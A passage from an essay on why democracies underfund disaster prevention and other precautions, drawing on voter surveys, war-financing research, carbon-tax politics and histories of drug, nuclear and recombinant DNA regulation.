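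### How one dollar saves fifteen

Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of prevention spending avoids about $15 of damage. They first measured how damage in a county changed after the government had spent more on prevention there. A 1% increase in prevention spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. In national totals:

damage avoided = 0.105% × $47.0 billion = $49.4 million

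extra spending = 1% × $670 million = $6.7 million

damage avoided per dollar = $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

That is the saving in a single cycle, but a levee also prevents damage in later ones. Healy and Malhotra assumed that levees and other works lose 6% of their value each year and that money could earn 4% interest elsewhere, which makes each cycle's saving worth about 68% of the one before. The total over all future cycles is about $15.

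The study's margin of error puts the total saved per dollar spent between about $3 and about $27. Even $3 would make prevention a very good investment, and the estimate counts only property and crops, so any lives saved would be a further benefit. But $15 is an average for past projects, and if governments fund the most urgent work first, the next dollar will save less. The figure also can't be applied to a danger with no record of damage.

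### Asked directly, people want prevention

Healy and Malhotra concluded from how people voted that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, instead surveyed 2,618 Americans, asking them to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino took this as a slight preference for relief, but by their count the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. On that measure, the public wanted far more prevention than it was getting.

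Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparation than anyone else, whether exposure was measured by people's own accounts or by official records of damage and injuries in their counties. This is some evidence against Tocqueville's belief that democracies learn only from experience. It does not refute him, because people across the country might learn from a famous disaster through the news, and comparing victims with everyone else would miss that.

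Telling respondents how much preparation could save had a modest effect, considering how extreme the claimed savings were. Some respondents read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave an average of about $49 million to preparation, compared with $44 million among the others.

Bechtel and Mannino also asked people about a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million, on a river that flooded once every ten years. They randomly set the dam's price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support on a 100-point scale fell only from about 68 at the lowest price to 63 at the highest. People may have thought the dam was worth even $14 million. However, the question did not say how much they would pay themselves, and some probably gave little attention to the price.

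*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the strongest challenge to the idea that voters are short-sighted. It reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should prioritise spending on prevention, while 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters, Republicans and people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

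Gilens and his colleagues tested in several ways whether this preference for prevention was shallow. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked people to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. After reading ten arguments for putting relief first, respondents still favoured prevention by almost as much as before. The spending questions included a warning that an increase might require higher taxes, and 29% still wanted "much more" spent on prevention, compared with 22% for relief.

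They then asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to increase disaster spending, or refused to increase it to avoid those measures. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

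Referendum results provide some evidence that voters support disaster prevention. Gilens and colleagues found 11 general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which a state legislature asked voters to approve a measure devoted to it. Voters passed nine of the 11 (82%), compared with 75% of legislature-proposed referendums on all subjects over a similar period, so a single different result would have reversed the comparison. Legislators also choose what to put on the ballot, and some of these votes came soon after a disaster. California's $4.1 billion flood-control measure won 64% of the vote in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, and its supporters mentioned Katrina in their official ballot argument. These votes are good evidence that people will approve prevention measures when asked at a favorable time.

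Other recent experiments also find no general preference for relief. *Prevention or relief* (2026), published in the journal *Disasters*, asked Americans about a fictional town under threat of flooding. Participants supported prevention as much as relief, and preferred prevention when the story portrayed the residents as uncooperative. Kim's student poster, *Prevention or Relief*, describes what appears to be an earlier version with 397 participants. That version stated a cost of about $100 per taxpayer, but it also told the prevention group that the river would rise that year and cause at least $100 million in damage, a certainty that people don't have when deciding whether to pay for real precautions.

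### How people can want prevention and not vote for it

The surveys and the election results are compatible if most voters never learn what the government has spent on prevention. A simple calculation shows how:

votes gained = share of voters who know about the spending × effect on those who know

In the governor experiment, everyone knew about the programmes, and prevention had 3.3 times the effect of relief. In a real election where 60% of voters know about a relief programme, prevention would win more votes than relief only if more than about 18% knew about the prevention programme. News coverage favours relief, so awareness of prevention may well be lower than that.

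Publicity may affect whether voters reward this spending. Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for disaster preparation and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in counties with a grant than elsewhere. However, the government chose the communities, so other differences between them and the rest of the country could explain the gap.

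Voters notice when prevention fails. Gilens and his colleagues cite a survey from a large American city that had flooded badly shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents had an opinion on whether government policies had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and those opinions were related to whether they opposed the mayor.

Voters may also doubt that prevention works, so lack of knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness*, ran a conjoint experiment in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. Participants chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament who had made different efforts before and after a flood, and they rewarded relief more than preparation. But when the description said that the preparation had worked, they valued it about as much as relief that had worked. Hartmann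 concludes that voters expect preparation to fail more often than relief.

This exposes a weakness in the American survey. Gilens and his colleagues defined prevention to respondents as spending "to prevent a future disaster", which comes close to promising that it will succeed, and never said how much taxes would rise. Their results are convincing evidence that Americans like the idea of prevention and would like a politician who delivered it, but not of how large a tax increase it would take to change people's minds.

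How strongly voters care about prevention also matters. In the experiment, disaster spending was almost the only thing people knew about the governor. In a real election, the governor also has a party, a record on crime and an opponent, so a voter can sincerely favour better levees without ever basing their vote on the issue.

Politicians seem to underestimate voters' support for disaster preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed American state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022). The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and his colleagues' summary, people on average wanted their state to spend about six times as much on each as it did. Yet legislators typically thought the public cared more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters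 care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

Legislators also reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. That could be sensible for a legislator who mainly wants to be re-elected, because if voters want prevention but do not notice it, relief still wins more votes. Correcting legislators' beliefs about what voters want would then change little unless voters also learned who had funded prevention.

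The study found that information about a state's past disaster losses could increase support for preparedness, even without predictions of future losses. This is less encouraging for dangers that have not yet appeared, because governments have no past losses to cite.

### Swine flu in 1976

In 1976 the US government paid for an expensive precaution against a flu pandemic that never came. Early that year a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus normally found in pigs. Tests showed that it had spread to other soldiers at the base. Experts thought the virus might be related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. In March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress approved the money within weeks.

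Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers against lawsuits, and the manufacturers would not go ahead without cover. In August Congress transferred the liability to the federal government, and vaccination began in October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, but the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix. Doctors had also reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred in all.

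The decision to prepare could still have been reasonable. Suppose there was a 2% chance of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, and the vaccine would have prevented half the deaths. The programme would then have saved 1,000 lives on average. But people could see only the patients with paralysis. The next administration dismissed the director of the Center for Disease Control, David Sencer, who had pressed for the programme.

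Ford lost the presidential election in November, before the government stopped the vaccinations, and there is little reason to think that swine flu decided the result. Officials made avoidable mistakes. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the affair for the new health secretary, criticised them for deciding at the same time to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone. The government could have produced the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. Waiting would have left people less protected against a fast epidemic, but exposed nobody to the side effects of a vaccine they turned out not to need.

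### The Year 2000 repairs

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent the late 1990s correcting them. The US Commerce Department put the American cost at about $100 billion, of which the federal government paid around $8.5 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been invented or exaggerated.

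Sceptics pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less and also had few problems. This is a fair argument against some of the spending, but not all of it, because those countries depended less on old custom-built software and could use corrected products and methods that others had paid to develop. Some of the errors engineers missed were also serious. In January 2000, a laboratory computer in Sheffield, England, began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

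The Y2K repairs were unusually easy to justify. Everyone knew when the failures would occur, and an engineer could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. Companies also paid for most of the repairs themselves, to protect their own businesses. The episode is therefore weak evidence that voters will pay heavily for protection against an uncertain threat. It more strongly suggests that people give little credit to a precaution when nothing goes wrong afterward, even if engineers can show them the faults they fixed.

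### Pandemic budgets after Covid-19

Even after Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, Congress did not provide the $88 billion that the Biden administration requested to prepare for future pandemics. Congress had spent about $4.6 trillion on its response to Covid-19, much of it on payments to households and businesses. In September 2021 the administration proposed a preparedness plan that would cost about $65 billion over seven to ten years. The request for $88 billion over five years followed in its March 2022 budget, and was about 2% of what Congress had spent on the response. A law passed that December reorganised the agencies responsible for preparedness but provided little new money.

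International funding fell short as well. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that preparing properly for pandemics would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide, and that international donors needed to provide $10.5 billion a year more than they already did. The Pandemic Fund, which donors set up at the World Bank that year, started with about $2 billion. By the end of 2024 it had awarded $885 million in two rounds of grants, less than a tenth of one year's shortfall.

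The United States then began to cut money it had already committed. In August 2025 the health department wound down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the fastest Covid-19 vaccines. Earlier that year it had cancelled a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. The department said it doubted the technology's safety and effectiveness, so the cuts do not necessarily mean it thought voters would no longer pay for preparedness.

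Public support had weakened only a little when Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023. Support for more prevention spending was 6.6 points lower than in 2021, and support for more relief spending was 3 points lower, but people still strongly preferred prevention to relief. In the first survey, even in the most sceptical groups, most people thought the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic before Covid-19. The $88 billion request seems to have failed less because the public opposed it than because few voters would have noticed whether Congress approved it, and in 2022 they were much more worried about inflation.

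Attention has faded after other disasters too. In surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite, 30% of New Orleans residents in late 2006, a year after Katrina, named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern. The two questions differed, so the real decline was probably smaller. Efforts to protect the city had also lagged after Hurricane Betsy flooded it in 1965. The federal government began a project to improve the levees and planned to finish by 1978, but the completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

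## Does it matter who pays and whether voters notice?

American voters rewarded relief money that went directly to individuals and ignored spending on levees. They may treat costs the same way, resenting a charge on petrol but overlooking an equal sum added to the national debt. Researchers have tested this idea most directly with war, because governments have paid for wars in very different ways.

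### Taxes, debt and support for war

Until the Second World War, American governments usually raised taxes to help pay for major wars. *Taxing Wars*, by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, describes how they came to rely on borrowing instead. Tankel's *How Are America's Wars Financed?* summarises her two main reasons: the later wars were limited and seemed less important to the country's survival, and the welfare state had already raised peacetime taxes. According to The Daily Signal's *The Evolution of War Funding*, Kreps calls the second reason a "ceiling effect", in which people think they already pay enough for both weapons and welfare. George W. Bush's administration cut taxes while fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq.

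The change was more gradual than this suggests, since higher taxes paid for most of the Korean War. During the Vietnam War, President Johnson's advisers urged him to raise taxes, but he delayed. In the Niskanen Center's *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending* (2018), Kreps says Johnson feared that a tax would turn people against the war and make them look harder at his social programmes. Congress added a 10% surcharge to income tax in 1968, and the United States has not had a war tax since.

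In *Borrowing Support for War*, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017) tested whether Johnson was right to worry. They described imaginary wars to people in the United States and Britain, and told some that a new tax would pay for the war. Daily Kos' *When people have to pay a discrete tax to fund it* gives the main results, from 2,500 Americans and 2,122 Britons.

| Comparison | Fall in support |
|---|---|
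| War tax, British average | 12 points |
| War tax, American average | 10 points |
| War tax, war for the national interest | 8 points |
| War tax, war to promote values | 12 points |
| War tax, American follow-up | 12 points |
| Casualties, American follow-up | 20 points |

The war tax reduced support for defending a key ally from 51.7% to 43.6%. Kreps has said that a war tax brings "about 16 percent less support". That matches this result if she meant 16% of the original supporters, but she illustrated it with a much larger drop, from 50% to 35%. The eight-point estimate is safer, and a drop of that size can still turn a narrow majority into a minority. The follow-up suggests that people care more about deaths than taxes, although this must depend on the number of deaths and the size of the tax described in the survey.

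*Self-interest, partisanship, and the conditional influence of taxation on support for war* (Kriner, Lechase and Cappella Zielinski, 2018) found that broad taxes that fell most heavily on poorer people reduced support for war, but taxes on the wealthy did not. People judged the taxes partly by their own finances and partly by their party loyalty.

Governments can borrow to pay for precautions as well as wars. Matt DiGiuseppe described to the Niskanen Center a worldwide study of military spending since 1980, which found that governments that could borrow easily spent more when they faced a threat, while those that could not did not find the money elsewhere. He thinks politicians are reluctant to raise taxes or cut services for defence. If so, a country's credit rating may affect how well it prepares for a danger, whatever its voters think of it.

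### Who has to fight

Conscription is a more personal burden than a tax. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) found in a survey experiment that Americans were less willing to support a war if it involved a draft. The result held in several settings, and Horowitz and Levendusky attributed it to self-interest.

The Vietnam draft provides strong real-life evidence that a personal burden can change someone's politics, because a lottery assigned the burden at random. From December 1969, the lottery used birthdays to decide which young men the army would call first. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker compared men with low numbers, who were likely to be called, with men whose high numbers kept them safe. The men with low numbers became more opposed to the war and more likely to vote Democratic, and interviews in the 1990s still showed traces of the difference, according to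 an abstract quoted in The National Interest's *Public Cares More about Policies that Impose Costs or Confer Benefits* (2011).

But self-interest does not explain everything. Blankshain, Cohn and Kriner (2022), in *Citizens to Soldiers*, also found that a draft reduced support for military action, but calling up the reserves did not, although that too would affect many families. People who expected to bear a personal burden were no less supportive than others. Perhaps people object to compulsion, or think that reservists have agreed to the risk.

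Fairness matters to some people too. Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, asked Americans about defending South Korea. A draft reduced support among Democrats, but by less if it would share the sacrifice more equally between rich and poor. Neither the draft nor its effect on equality changed Republicans' support. In a second experiment, about a terrorist attack on an American base, a draft reduced support in both parties, and again equality affected only Democrats' support (Peace Science Digest's *Military Draft, Inequality, and War Support*).

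If drafts make wars unpopular, countries with drafts should start fewer conflicts. Margulies (2024), in *Drafting restraint*, looked for this pattern in 177 states between 1816 and 2011 and did not find it. If anything, conscription was associated with more conflicts. Countries that expect to fight may be more likely to introduce a draft, which would hide any restraining effect.

Another explanation is that most drafts affect few people. Margulies notes that draftees made up fewer than 20% of draft-age Americans who served during the Vietnam era, and that more than 57% of eligible men legally avoided service. Governments can also shift the burden away from voters whose support they most need. Atkinson et al. found that Vietnam deaths were 32% higher in counties with uncompetitive elections than in counties with competitive ones. The gap closed after the lottery took away officials' power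 to choose whom to draft.

According to GZERO Media's *Does America need a draft?*, fewer than 20% of Americans want the draft back. Yet in a January 2013 referendum, about 60% of Austrian voters chose to keep conscription, although their country faced no obvious enemy. GZERO Media suggests that people accept compulsory service if the danger is clear or if they trust their government and one another. Austrians had that trust, but many who voted for conscription were too old to serve.

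### Impatience or doubt?

Trust may also explain why people dislike paying now for benefits later. A simple formula separates impatience from doubt that the benefit will ever arrive:

value today = benefit × (1 − impatience)ᵗ × (1 − yearly risk of a broken promise)ᵗ

Suppose a policy promises $1,000 in 40 years. An impatient person who discounts future benefits by 2% a year, but trusts the government completely, values it at about $446. A perfectly patient person who thinks there is a 2% chance each year that politicians will abandon the policy values it at the same amount. A more reliable government would make the policy more valuable only to the second person.

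In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) asked 1,067 Americans about a plan to raise taxes and cut Social Security pensions slightly, starting immediately, to prevent much larger tax rises and cuts when the system ran short of money. Some people read that the shortage would come in 5 years, others in 10 or 40. About 59% opposed the plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 lower when the shortage was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away.

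In some versions, longer waits came with larger benefits, but this made no detectable difference. So people noticed the delay but didn't work out whether the benefits justified it.

Trust in government not to waste money made a much greater difference. Moving the benefit from 5 to 40 years away reduced willingness to pay by 18.4 points on a 100-point scale among people who thought the government wasted "a lot" of tax money, but had no detectable effect among people who thought it wasted less. Opinions about whether politicians were crooked, or whom they served, did not change the effect of delay.

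This result is suggestive but fragile. It appeared on the question about willingness to pay, and was strongest among people who were given no reassurance in the survey that the plan would work. On a combined measure of support, the role of trust was not statistically significant. Researchers also cannot assign trust at random, so the trusting respondents may have differed from the others in other ways.

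Later experiments avoided that last problem by varying the institution instead. Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, report that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment if the money went into a trust fund reserved for them. They were also much more willing to pay a higher fuel tax for infrastructure if their local government, not Congress, oversaw the project. Impatience alone cannot explain these differences, because the wait was the same. But a legal promise still has to be believable, and critics have long called Social Security's trust fund an accounting fiction.

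### What happened to carbon prices

Climate policy has tested these ideas on real voters. A carbon price makes people pay now to reduce harm that will mostly come decades later, and drivers can see the charge at every filling station.

The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) measured how cost affects support for climate agreements in a conjoint experiment with 8,500 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. People chose between agreements that differed in their cost to the average household, the number of countries taking part and other features. The cost ranged from 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP, but respondents saw it as a monthly sum. Raising it from the lowest to the highest level reduced support by roughly 30 percentage points. Support was also higher when more countries took part.

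The experiment on aid to Ukraine found a much smaller effect of cost, about 5 points, but it also tested a much narrower range of costs. For each 1% of GDP, support fell by about 13 points in the Ukraine experiment and 15 in the climate one. The Ukraine experiment stated the cost as a share of GDP and not as a household bill, so people may react to abstract costs more than sceptics assume, although the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

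Australia introduced a carbon price of A$23 a tonne in July 2012. A few hundred large emitters paid it and passed on much of the cost. The Treasury expected it to cost the average household A$9.90 a week, and the government offered tax cuts and payments worth slightly more. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, promised to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election and repealed it in July 2014. Julia Gillard, the prime minister who introduced it, had promised before the 2010 election not to have a carbon tax, so some voters may have been punishing the broken promise.

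In France, a planned rise in fuel taxes set off the yellow vest protests in November 2018. The rise was 6.5 cents a litre on diesel and 2.9 cents on petrol. A household that used 1,000 litres of diesel a year would have paid €65 more, or about 0.2% of an income of €30,000. But fuel prices had already risen sharply, many protesters depended on their cars, and President Macron had recently cut taxes on wealth. The government cancelled the rise in December.

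The economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked about 3,000 French people about a carbon tax that would return all the money in equal payments to every adult. About 70% would have gained money, but only 14% thought they would. Most rejected the plan. Many also doubted that it would help the environment, so they saw little reason to pay for it.

Canada returned most of the proceeds of its consumer carbon charge to households. The charge began in 2019 and reached C$80 a tonne in 2024, or about 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol. The parliamentary budget officer calculated that most families received more in rebates than they paid in the charge itself. Surveys by Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found that many Canadians did not know about the rebate or underestimated it. Telling people the true amount did not increase support for the charge and may have reduced it among Conservative voters.

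The charge survived two national elections before inflation and a Conservative campaign made it a serious liability. Mark Carney, the new Liberal prime minister, ended it in April 2025, shortly before an election that his party won. Its scheduled increase every April may have hurt it by giving opponents a new price rise to attack. In later research with Lukas van Lieshout, Bechtel and Scheve found that people preferred constant costs to costs that started low and increased.

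Despite these defeats, most people say they would pay something. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, and 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. The share was 62% in the richest fifth of countries and 78% in the poorest fifth. On average, people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would give that much, and they underestimated the true share in every country.

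Answering a survey costs nothing, and a voluntary contribution, unlike a tax, leaves people in control of their money. The French protests over a much smaller sum are a good reason not to treat the 69% who said they would contribute as supporters of a tax. People's tendency to underestimate how many others would contribute may matter more. Many people are more willing to contribute if they think others will, and a politician who makes the same mistake may not propose a policy that most voters would accept.

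### Costs that fewer voters notice

When Carney ended the consumer charge, he kept the carbon price for large industrial emitters. Abbott's government in Australia also kept the renewable energy target, which added to electricity bills, but weakened it. The European Union has charged power stations and factories for their emissions since 2005, but it postponed a similar charge on petrol and heating fuel from 2027 to 2028. In the United States, Congress did not raise the federal petrol tax for more than thirty years after 1993, while governments tightened fuel-economy standards several times.

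Consumers pay for these rules too, through the price of a car or a bag of cement, but receipts don't list the cost separately. A cost that people hear little about may have little effect on their opinions. Similarly, Fetzer and colleagues found that combat deaths increased support for withdrawal less when major sports matches reduced news coverage of the deaths.

When a policy's costs fall on companies rather than voters, the companies notice. In 2010 the Australian government proposed a tax on the large profits of mining companies, which most voters would never have paid. The industry spent about A$22 million on advertisements in under two months. The prime minister, Kevin Rudd, lost his job in June, partly because of the dispute, and his successor negotiated a much weaker tax with the three largest companies. American fuel-economy standards survived for fifty years, but in 2025 Congress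 cut the penalty for breaking them to zero, without much demand from voters. The costs of export controls on AI chips also fall first on a few companies with good access to government.

The cases suggest that policies are easily overturned when they impose visible costs on many people, and meet organised opposition when the costs fall on a few firms. Sweden's carbon tax is an important exception. Drivers pay it at the pump, yet it has lasted since 1991 and its rate has risen above €100 a tonne. Sweden introduced it together with large cuts in income tax. Even in France, the protests stopped only the increase in the carbon tax, and the existing tax stayed at €44.60 a tonne. People seem to object more to a new cost than to one they are used to.

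Voters notice costs imposed on firms if opponents can explain them. Only companies paid Australia's carbon price directly, but opposition leader Tony Abbott persuaded voters that it was a tax on them. In 2023, Germany's government planned to require new heating systems to run mostly on renewable energy. This was a regulation rather than a tax, but homeowners could easily find out the price of a heat pump, and the government weakened the plan after a furious public argument.

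Voters in Washington State rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. The legislature then made fuel suppliers and other large polluters buy permits, which raised petrol prices. Opponents forced a repeal vote in 2024 and campaigned on those prices, but 62% voted to keep the law. Its defenders had money from large companies and could point to transport and clean-air projects that the permits paid for. So voters can accept a cost they have noticed, at least if they can also see what it pays for.

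### Is it fair to hide the bill?

Kreps objects to hidden war costs because citizens are supposed to restrain their leaders by asking whether a war is worth the price, and they have little reason to ask when the government borrows to fund it. Tankel adds that accountability lets a democracy decide at the time, "rather than down the road", whether to pay. The objection also applies to precautions, because voters who cannot see what a safety rule costs cannot tell whether it is wasteful. Economists generally find that fuel-economy standards cost several times as much as a fuel tax that would save the same amount of petrol, and part of the standards' political appeal is that drivers do not notice the cost.

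Defenders of less visible costs can reply that a visible charge can also mislead voters. Canadians saw the carbon charge whenever they bought petrol but often missed the rebate, and nobody could see the climate damage the charge prevented. If the benefits of a precaution are invisible, making only its cost visible will bias people against it. Defenders can also say that a cost missing from a receipt can still be public. A legislature can publish an estimate of the cost, debate the policy and vote on it, and voters can remove the members who supported it.

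I find this reply convincing only when the government publishes the estimate. Otherwise it would excuse almost anything, since officials who believe in a policy nearly always think voters underrate its benefits. The leaders who kept American troops in Afghanistan for twenty years could have said the same. A better answer to public doubt, which Jacobs and Matthews tested, is to state the cost openly and give people a reason to believe the money will achieve its purpose.

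Politicians have reason to doubt that voters will reward this honesty. In the roundtable that Tankel introduced, John Schuessler argues that the public rewards leaders who pretend there are no trade-offs. Anthony Dworkin, also in the roundtable, points out that voters did not ignore the Iraq War, even though the government borrowed to pay for it. He cites an analysis that called the war the single most important cause of Barack Obama's victory in 2008. But that election came five years after the invasion, and Bush had already won a second term.

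## Have democracies restricted technologies before they did harm?

A rule on a new technology usually costs voters less than a carbon price does, at least at first. The firm or laboratory that wants to use the technology pays to comply, and customers go without something they have never had. That should make acting early easier, but most scholars think governments still wait for a disaster. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call this "a commonplace assertion among scholars of regulation". In the standard account, a dramatic event shows the harm an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and politicians pass a law.

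The idea that disasters prompt governments to restrict technologies is hard to test, because anyone who starts from a famous law and looks back for a disaster will probably find one. A proper test would compare how often governments act after a disaster with how often they act without one. Some disasters lead to very little government action. In October 1924, five workers died after making a lead additive for petrol at a refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales, but a federal committee found no good grounds for a ban, and the United States did not finish removing lead from ordinary petrol until 1996.

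### American drug laws

In June 1933 a senator introduced a bill to replace the weak food and drug law of 1906. Congress passed a version of it five years and a day later, according to *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a history by Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill. He thought that some law was always likely to pass, and that the fight was over how strong it would be. Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the government's power to seize their products, and apple growers objected to the bill's limits on pesticide residues. The public barely noticed the bill, and the New York Times put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

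In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for infections. The company's pharmacist had checked the liquid's appearance, flavour and smell, but not whether the solvent was poisonous. The product killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which legally implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not.

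Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the deaths "hastened" a law that had stalled after Congress had settled most of the arguments. Cavers credits the deaths with a new clause that required companies to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The earlier bills lacked this clause, so they might not have prevented the deaths. The drafters of 1933 had not proposed a licensing system, which Cavers believed would have been politically impracticable. After the deaths, the Senate passed without debate a bill for advance clearance of new drugs, while the argument about apples continued almost to the end.

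So the tragedy explains the licensing of drugs much better than it explains the rest of the 1938 law. Even the licensing was mild, since a company could start selling a drug after 60 days if the FDA had not objected.

Congress strengthened the drug-approval law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Nearly all of them lived abroad, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers reported Kelsey's story that July. By October Congress had passed a law that made companies wait for explicit approval and prove that their drugs worked. It left out Kefauver's proposals to lower prices, which the industry had opposed most strongly. The new requirement to prove that drugs worked would not have stopped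 thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. As with rearmament, a highly publicized event led to the adoption of a plan that officials and politicians had prepared for other reasons.

Drug companies paid for the new trials, and patients waited longer for new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen from about 42 before the law to about 16 after it. Some of that fall had other causes, since the number was already dropping before 1962 and other countries saw declines too. Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, accepts that some people may die waiting for the FDA to approve an effective cure. He attributes the agency's unusual power to its reputation for protecting patients.

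For decades few patients complained about the delays. That changed with AIDS, because people with the disease knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for and had organised. In October 1988 they surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and the agency later created faster routes to approval. But it still required companies to get permission before selling a new drug.

### Nuclear power

The United States began licensing civil nuclear reactors in 1954, three years before its first full-scale nuclear power station opened. No civil reactor had hurt anyone, but the public knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

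The 1954 law demanded less of a sacrifice than its licensing rules suggest, because it relaxed an older law. Since 1946 only the federal government had been allowed to own reactors. The 1954 law let private companies build and run them if they got a construction permit and then an operating licence. Companies still feared lawsuits. In 1957 a government study estimated that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Congress responded that year by limiting the industry's liability to $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. Taxpayers and potential victims therefore took on much of the risk without being charged for it directly.

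Reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s, as interest rates rose and regulators added requirements. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Most of the causes predated the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island melted part of a reactor's core but released little radiation, and there is no clear evidence that it killed anyone. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded better training, changes to control rooms and evacuation plans. In CBS News polls, approval for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% just after the accident. Jessica Lovering and colleagues later found that reactors under construction at the time cost nearly three times as much to build as those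 already finished. The accident cannot explain all of that difference, since costs had already been rising for a decade.

Long Island's electric utility spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham nuclear reactor. The county government refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant closed without ever selling electricity commercially. Customers paid for it through their bills for decades. Americans also breathed more pollution from coal plants than they would have if utilities had finished more reactors, although hardly anyone would have blamed a nuclear regulator for that.

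Austria provides better evidence of what a public will give up. In November 1978, four months before the Three Mile Island accident, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected starting up the country's first nuclear power station, which was already complete. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the ban is still in force. Some people may have voted no to hurt Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Still, the electorate knowingly gave up a finished power station over a danger that had not yet appeared on a large scale at any civil reactor.

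The US licensing system for nuclear reactors has lasted for more than seventy years. The federal government has recently tried to speed it up, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists asked for limits on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. At a conference in 1973, some worried that it could accidentally turn a harmless organism into a source of infectious disease. In July 1974 a committee of leading researchers published a letter in *Science* and other journals asking colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes new to their species, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can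 pass to one another. Nobody had fallen ill, but according to *Trust in Science*, researchers were afraid because they could not predict how the new combinations would behave.

The voluntary halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for experiments that looked riskier. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that most participants were excited about the work they were going to do. They had paused research that they fully expected to resume.

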